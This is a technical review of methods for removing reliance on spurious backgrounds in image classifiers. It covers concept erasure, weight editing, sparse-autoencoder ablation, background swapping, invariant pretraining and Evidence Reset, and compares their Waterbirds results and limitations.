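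Their examples suggest when such a limit is safe. In ten photographs of bird feeders without hummingbirds, the feeder component added 2.9 to 5.9 points to the "hummingbird" score, relative to the average for that class. In five random training photographs of hummingbirds, it added between −1.0 and 2.2. A limit would therefore affect the photographs without hummingbirds far more than those with them. The graffiti component is less safe to limit. It added 2.4 to 4.0 points in five photographs of graffiti without a freight car, but up to 7.7 in photographs of real freight cars. Limiting it would also lower the score for the correct answer, and the network would then have to recognise the freight car by its other features.

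SpuFix does not need pure neurons, because each component is a direction across the whole layer. It can still do damage if a direction combines object and background features.

### Erasing a direction

Linear concept erasure changes a layer's activity so that no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept in it. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, does this with the smallest possible average change. For a concept with two values, such as water and land, the average activity must be the same for both after erasure.

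This requirement can also damage the bird feature. Suppose one neuron carries the bird, B, and another the background, W, as in the toy example, and both kinds of bird are equally common. If B and W agree in 95% of the images, B also predicts the background, so LEACE has to change both neurons. It turns the first into B − 0.9W and sets the second to zero. On balanced data, B and W are uncorrelated, so LEACE leaves the first neuron unchanged.

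| Image | Original bird neuron | After erasure fitted to skewed data | After erasure fitted to balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | −1.9 | −1 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −0.1 | −1 |

With skewed data, the signs are still correct, but the outputs for the usual combinations of bird and background are now very close to zero. If reeds reduce B from 1 to 0.8 for a waterbird on water, the neuron's output becomes −0.1 and the classifier misclassifies the bird as a landbird. The erasure is also incomplete. An output of 0.1 still means water and 1.9 still means land, so a later non-linear layer could recover the background. Erasure therefore works best with the kind of balanced data that last-layer retraining uses.

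Erasure can still work when neurons mix features. If two neurons carry the bird and background signals as B + 1.5W and B − 1.5W, erasure on balanced data turns both into B. But if the layer has only the neuron ReLU(B + 1.5W), erasure can equalise its average outputs for water and land only by making the output constant, which also deletes the bird signal. Adding the neuron ReLU(B − 1.5W) solves this because erasure can then keep the sum of the two.

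P-ClArC, an older method that projects out an unwanted direction, can severely reduce accuracy. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*. They added a meaningless pattern to some training images of one class, so that the network learned to use the pattern. The table below shows that P-ClArC made accuracy on that class almost the same with and without the pattern, but reduced both to below 20%. Since the pattern appeared only with that class, the direction P-ClArC removed may have contained much of what the network used to recognise the class.

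### Editing the weights

Yang and colleagues' own method edits a layer's weights. It treats the layer as a memory in which a weight matrix M turns an input k into an output Mk. Given an image with the unwanted pattern and a clean copy, the method changes M so that the input from the first image, k\*, produces the output v\* that the layer gives for the second:

M′ = M + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

C summarises how the layer's usual inputs vary together, and the method fits the vector Λ to bring the output for k\* close to v\*. The output for any other input k changes by Λ × (k\* · C⁻¹k), so it stays almost the same when k\* · C⁻¹k is near zero.

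The best layer to edit varies between cases. To find it, Yang and colleagues gradually turn the image with the pattern into the clean one and estimate how much each layer contributes to the change in the prediction. They edit the layer where they expect an edit to have the largest effect, and repeat until the predictions for the two images agree closely enough or overall accuracy has fallen too far.

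The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two columns cover only the affected class. Editing used 20 cleaned images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 10 for the skin lesions. The pattern in the skin lesion images was a coloured patch, which appears in many real photographs of benign lesions.

| Dataset and method | All test images | Affected class, no pattern | Affected class, with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
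| CIFAR-10, original network | 94.0 | 94.4 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, P-ClArC | 88.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
| CIFAR-10, editing | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| ImageNet, original network | 69.0 | 81.3 | 91.7 |
| ImageNet, P-ClArC | 66.8 | 8.3 | 10.9 |
| ImageNet, editing | 68.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| Skin lesions, original network | 79.0 | 61.5 | 87.5 |
| Skin lesions, editing | 80.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 |

Editing the network with a single cleaned image reduced the gap on CIFAR-10 from 5.6 points to 1.9. This is impressive, but patches are easy to remove because they look much the same every time and can be painted over. Lakes vary far more, and it is not obvious what a cleaned image of a duck on a lake would show. If the input k\* mixes duck and water, the edit may also change how the network treats ducks.

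### Switching off units in CLIP

Sparse autoencoders could remove background features more precisely, because their units should separate concepts that neurons mix. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on each layer of a CLIP model, with 49,152 units for 768 neurons. They compared each unit's average activity on training images with and without a given background, and selected the units whose difference exceeded a threshold chosen using validation images. They then set the selected units to zero and tested zero-shot classification.

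The gains on Waterbirds were small. At the best layer, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.6%, and average accuracy from 68.8% to 72.0%. At seven of the twelve layers, the worst group did not improve. When Joseph and colleagues allowed the other groups to lose up to 4%, worst-group accuracy reached at most 36.6%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. On CelebA, where hair colour was the spurious feature and gender the label, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1%.

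Applying the same procedure to the original neurons had no effect on Waterbirds at any layer. Mixed neurons would explain this, since switching off a neuron that responds to both water and birds removes some information about each. However, the autoencoder also had 64 times as many units to select from, so it was more likely to contain a helpful set by chance.

Joseph and colleagues' method for selecting units could also remove core features, even from a perfect autoencoder. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the images with water show waterbirds, compared with less than 2% of those with land. A unit that responded only to webbed feet would therefore be much more active on images with water, and the method would switch it off. Comparing images with water and land separately for each kind of bird would avoid this.

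Removal can also miss some of the units that respond to background features. The melanoma detector described earlier still reacted to red skin after Dreyer, Berend and colleagues deleted 40 neurons that responded to irrelevant features.

### Directing a transformer's attention to the object

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) trains a vision transformer to base its answers on particular parts of the image. A language model lists concepts for each class, such as "wings" and "long beak" for a bird, and a segmentation model finds them in the images. A relevance map estimates how much each patch contributed to the answer. During fine-tuning, one loss term raises relevance on the concepts, a second lowers it elsewhere, and a third keeps the network's answers close to its original ones.

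The researchers needed only 1,500 images for fine-tuning, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. Averaged over four networks (three transformers and one convolutional network), accuracy rose by seven to eight points on ImageNet-A, about six on ObjectNet, and about 0.4 on ordinary ImageNet. The gains on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet were just as large for classes not used in fine-tuning.

Most of the improvement in robustness doesn't depend on the concepts. Using masks of the whole object raised one transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 16.1% to 24.1%, compared with 26.1% for concept masks. But whole-object masks lowered its ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 80.3%, while concept masks raised it to 82.6%. One reason may be that the concepts can include useful surroundings. Elisha and colleagues give water as evidence for a duck, so their method doesn't try to remove every background.

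They also tested the method without the term that lowers relevance outside the concepts. The gain on ImageNet-A shrank from 8.0 points to 3.1, but the gain on ObjectNet only from 7.2 to 6.6. Suppressing the background therefore seems to matter on ImageNet-A and much less on ObjectNet. (The paper's tables disagree on this transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-A after fine-tuning, with figures from 24% to 28%.)

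This kind of training can change the network's features, so it does not need pure neurons to start with. Its weakness is that it relies on a relevance map. Transformers move information between patches, so even when the map highlights only the bird, the activity there may still carry information about the water.

### Finding the exceptions by clustering

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, look for birds on the wrong background without using background labels. They freeze the trained network and calculate its average activity for each class. They count an image as an exception if its activity is closer to another class's average than to its own class's average.

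In the toy example, suppose a layer carries 1.5W and B, so the background is the stronger feature. With 95% agreement, the average is (1.35, 1) for waterbirds and (−1.35, −1) for landbirds. A waterbird on land is at (−1.5, 1). Its squared distance is 8.1 from the waterbird average and 4.0 from the landbird average, so it counts as an exception. The method then averages the exceptions and the other waterbirds separately and takes the midpoint of the two averages, which is (0, 1) because the water feature cancels out.

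This works only if the background is strong enough, which at 95% agreement means at least about 5% stronger than the bird. If the layer carries W instead of 1.5W, the same bird is closer to the waterbird average and the method misses it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that weaker correlations may be a problem.

The next step gives each neuron one scale and one shift that bring its activity as close as possible to these midpoints. A pure background neuron gets a scale near zero, while a pure bird neuron keeps its activity. But scaling can't remove the water signal from a neuron that carries B + 1.5W without also shrinking the bird signal. Rotating the activations before scaling them might work better.

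Finally, Li and colleagues retrain the classifier on equal numbers of exceptions and other images. The table shows how much each step contributed for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds.

| Features and classifier | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original features, ordinary classifier | 72.6 |
| Rescaled features, ordinary classifier | 87.9 |
| Original features, classifier trained on equal groups | 86.9 |
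| Rescaled features, classifier trained on equal groups | 91.4 |

Either step achieves most of the gain by itself. The second is essentially last-layer retraining with guessed groups, so the success on Waterbirds does not depend on removing features. Over ten runs on Waterbirds, the full method averaged 91.1% accuracy on the worst group, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7%. Average accuracy fell more on other datasets. On CelebA, it fell by 6.9 points while worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 84.3%, and on chest X-rays, it fell by 7.8 points while worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 70.2%.

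### Swapping the backgrounds in training

Background swapping breaks the correlation between birds and backgrounds in the training images. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* first trains a small detector on 287 images in which someone has marked the patches that contain the bird. The detector then separates birds from backgrounds in the whole training set, and an image generator fills the holes the birds leave. During classifier training, each bird appears on a random background, with half the backgrounds taken from pictures of waterbirds and half from pictures of landbirds. This roughly balances water and land without any background labels.

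With the ordinary Waterbirds training set, the method reached a worst-group accuracy more than two points above the 90.7% of last-layer retraining. When the training set contained no birds on the wrong background, it reached 92.2%, compared with 15.1% for last-layer retraining and 27.6% for GroupDRO, which had no exceptions to learn from. Its average accuracy was 95.1%, higher than the 93.6% of ordinary training on the full set. Filling the holes carefully made little difference, and even scrambled pixels could work well.

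The method does not require identifying background neurons, so mixed neurons are not an obstacle. But it may not stop the network from learning background features, because feature contamination can happen even when backgrounds are uncorrelated with the label. Waterbirds would hardly reveal this, because its test images have the same kinds of backgrounds as its training images. Testing with birds on desert or city street backgrounds would be more informative.

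### Pretraining an encoder to ignore backgrounds

Zaazou and Thomas address this more directly by training an encoder to give the same output for a bird on any background. Their method has two steps:

1. Paste a cut-out bird onto many random backgrounds, run the pictures through the frozen encoder and average the outputs. The average serves as the target for that bird.
2. Unfreeze the encoder and train it to produce this target whenever the bird appears on a new background.

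The first step works if the encoder's output is roughly one vector for the bird plus one for the background. Averaging over many backgrounds then leaves the bird's vector plus a vector that is the same for every bird. To check the assumption, Zaazou and Thomas compared the output for an object pasted onto a background with the sum of the outputs for the object and background alone. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2. These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, because the encoders tend to place all natural images in similar directions, so even unrelated pictures would have some similarity.

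After this pretraining, they froze the encoder and fitted a linear classifier to skewed Waterbirds data. With CLIP, worst-group accuracy was 92.1% at a correlation of 95% and 91.8% at 100%. With SigLIP 2, it was 93.2% and 92.7%. Without the pretraining, worst-group accuracy at a correlation of 100% was below 25% for both encoders.

The claim of robustness to a perfect correlation holds only for the data used to fit the classifier. The pretraining images were made from the same collections of birds and scenes as Waterbirds, but with random backgrounds, so the encoder had already seen many birds on the "wrong" background. To measure the effect of these images, Zaazou and Thomas trained a control on them with ordinary class labels. For CLIP at a correlation of 100%, the control reached 71.4%, so the images alone account for about 70% of the improvement and the training target accounts for the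 rest.

Good targets matter even more outside Waterbirds. When the researchers replaced the targets with one arbitrary vector per class, the encoder still reached 90.2% accuracy on the worst group of a synthetic task, but only 11.7% on the worst group of a real-world task. The encoder had learned to ignore backgrounds but had lost much of its information about birds.

The method needs outlines of the objects, though not many. Outlines of 50 birds gave results within three points of those from about 5,000, as long as each bird appeared on enough backgrounds. Using rectangular boxes instead of outlines reduced worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%. Zaazou and Thomas also acknowledge that the encoder becomes worse at recognising backgrounds, which would be a serious problem for a fungus classifier that relies on the forest in the background.

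### Modelling the whole picture

A generative classifier learns what pictures with each label look like, without removing the background, and then chooses the label that makes a new picture most likely. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* uses diffusion models, which learn to remove artificial noise from pictures. The classifier adds noise to the picture, predicts that noise once for each label, and chooses the label with the smallest error.

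A generative model has to account for the bird as well as the water, so it can't rely on the background alone as an ordinary classifier can. On Waterbirds, the generative model reached 79.4% worst-group accuracy and 96.8% average accuracy, compared with 32.2% and 88.8% for an ordinary network. None of these networks was pretrained. Without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining reached only 53.9% worst-group accuracy, so the generative result is stronger than it first looks.

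The paper also uses a simple linear model to show when the approach fails. When the core feature varied little within each class, the generative classifier put almost no weight on the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples. When the core feature was four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than an ordinary one, both on familiar data and on the worst group. This suggests that a generative classifier would help most with birds when they are clearly visible and least when reeds often hide them. Diffusion classifiers also have to run the network many times for every label, which the paper describes as impractically slow.

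Neurons that respond to both the bird and the background matter little here unless they lose information about the bird. The method depends on how much weight the whole model gives to each, and the two don't have to be represented by separate neurons.

### The methods side by side on Waterbirds

The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The last row is for Evidence Reset, a method that rebuilds part of a network's activity as if the background were absent (Wang and Lu, 2026, *Inference Dynamics*).

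| Method | Network | Group labels | Other information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off SAE units | CLIP ViT-B/32, zero-shot | Background labels | None | 22.4 | 24.6 |
| Clustering | ResNet-50 | None | None | 72.6 | 91.1 |
| Background swapping | ResNet-50 | None | Birds marked in 287 images | 74.9 | over 92.7 |
| Background swapping, no exceptions in training | ResNet-50 | None | Birds marked in 287 images | 33.4 | 92.2 |
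| Background-invariant pretraining | CLIP ViT-B/16 | None | Bird outlines, extra pictures | 61.6 | 92.1 |
| Background-invariant pretraining, no exceptions in training | CLIP ViT-B/16 | None | Bird outlines, extra pictures | 24.5 | 91.8 |
| Generative classifier | Diffusion model, no pretraining | None | None | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| Evidence Reset | Average of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 | None | Bird outlines, including in test images | 75.8 | 93.8 |

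Only the rows for clustering and for background swapping on the ordinary training set are roughly comparable. Both use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and no group labels, although the researchers chose their training settings differently. The zero-shot model was not trained on Waterbirds, and the generative classifier was not pretrained. The background-invariant encoder was trained on additional images of birds on random backgrounds, and Evidence Reset is given the bird's location in every test image. The rows without exceptions describe a harder task.

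Last-layer retraining and GroupDRO had already exceeded 91% with a pretrained ResNet-50 when given group labels. The newer methods need fewer labels but therefore add little else on the ordinary version of Waterbirds. Their clearest advantage is on training sets without exceptions.

### When the background has already spread

Wang and Lu studied how late in a network its use of the background can still be undone. They paired each bird image with a copy whose background had been removed or replaced, and ran both through the network. At one layer at a time, they replaced the original image's activity at the background positions with the copy's activity, then ran the remaining layers on the result.

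The measure of success, which they call withdrawability, is

(original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the background).

If the "waterbird" score is 5 with the background and 2 without it, the background adds 3 points. Replacing the activity at an early layer might lower the score to 2.3, which removes 2.7 of those 3 points and gives a withdrawability of 0.9. If replacing it at a late layer lowers the score only to 4.7, withdrawability is 0.1, and most of the background's effect must be reaching the output from elsewhere. The paper also measures what share of the difference between the two runs remained at the background's original positions.

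The tests used ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. UrbanCars has two spurious features, the scene behind a car and an object beside it. In 80–89% of cases, the difference began to spread to other positions before withdrawability fell. In 86–93% of cases, withdrawability dropped and stayed low, and the drop typically came 57–66% of the way through the network. Wang and Lu call this "evidence lock-in". A correction before this point gave a worst-group accuracy six to nine points higher than the best correction after it.

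The experiment behind the title's claim that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed" removes the background only partway through the network, after the network has already received it in the first image. Some lock-in is also inevitable in a standard vision transformer, because the final layer uses only a single summary vector, and replacing the image patches just before that layer can't change the answer. The depth at which lock-in begins is therefore more informative than whether it occurs.

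The study also concerns positions rather than neurons. After lock-in, the activity at the bird's position may contain information about the water in a separate direction that a later layer can ignore. The result is therefore compatible with the success of last-layer retraining. But it also means that masking the background late in the network is likely to leave much of the background's influence in place. Joseph and colleagues similarly suspected that broad features such as land and water are easier to isolate in early layers.

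For each image, Evidence Reset chooses a layer before lock-in and replaces the activity at the background's positions with activity predicted from the rest of the image. The table compares it with simpler corrections on Waterbirds. The residual is the remaining distance between the final prediction and the prediction without the background, as a fraction of the original distance, so zero means the background's effect is completely removed.

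| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.8 | 75.8 | 0.89 |
| Last-layer retraining | 96.1 | 89.8 | 0.61 |
| Removing the background from the input | 94.1 | 85.7 | 0.36 |
| Reset at the best fixed layer | 96.0 | 91.4 | 0.27 |
| Evidence Reset | 96.3 | 93.8 | 0.14 |

By this measure, last-layer retraining fixes most of the errors but leaves much of the background's influence in place, so high worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that the background features were removed. On UrbanCars, Evidence Reset raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 77.3%, which still leaves about 23% of the worst group misclassified.

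Oddly, removing the background from the input works less well than removing it later. The edited pictures may differ too much from the complete ones the network was trained on, whereas the reset module learns from labelled training pictures to produce activity that leads to the right answer. The method also needs a mask of the background for every new image. With that mask, one could simply crop the picture to the bird, as Janouskova and colleagues did, also reaching a worst-group accuracy above 90%.

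### What would count as success on natural photographs?

Some evidence also comes from images other than pasted birds. Zaazou and Thomas fitted classifiers to data in which bird and background were perfectly correlated, then tested their encoders on natural photographs of two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal. Worst-group accuracy was more than ten points higher than with the original encoders. On NICO++, CLIP's worst-group accuracy at telling cars from trucks rose by 30 points, even though the pretraining pictures included no trucks.

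The CounterAnimal result for CLIP may be somewhat inflated, because the dataset was built from a CLIP model's failures and almost any retraining would remove the failures that were due to chance. This matters less for SigLIP 2 and does not apply to NICO++. But all these tests had only two classes and an artificially perfect correlation, so they do not show how much the method would help an ordinary classifier of hundreds of species.

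Camera-trap photographs would provide a more realistic test. Researchers could train one classifier with background removal and one without it on the same photographs, then compare their errors at familiar and new locations. If removal works, it should reduce errors at new locations without increasing them at familiar ones.

That result alone would not show that the background was responsible, because a method might instead make the classifier better at recognising animals. Repeating the comparison on pictures cropped to the animal would help to distinguish these explanations. A method that only removes dependence on backgrounds should gain much less on the crops, which contain little background. If it gains just as much there, it has probably improved something else.

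The test should also include species that are hard to see or tied to one habitat, since accuracy on them could fall the most. It should check whether the classifier starts relying on other background features, as Khani and Liang's linear model predicts.
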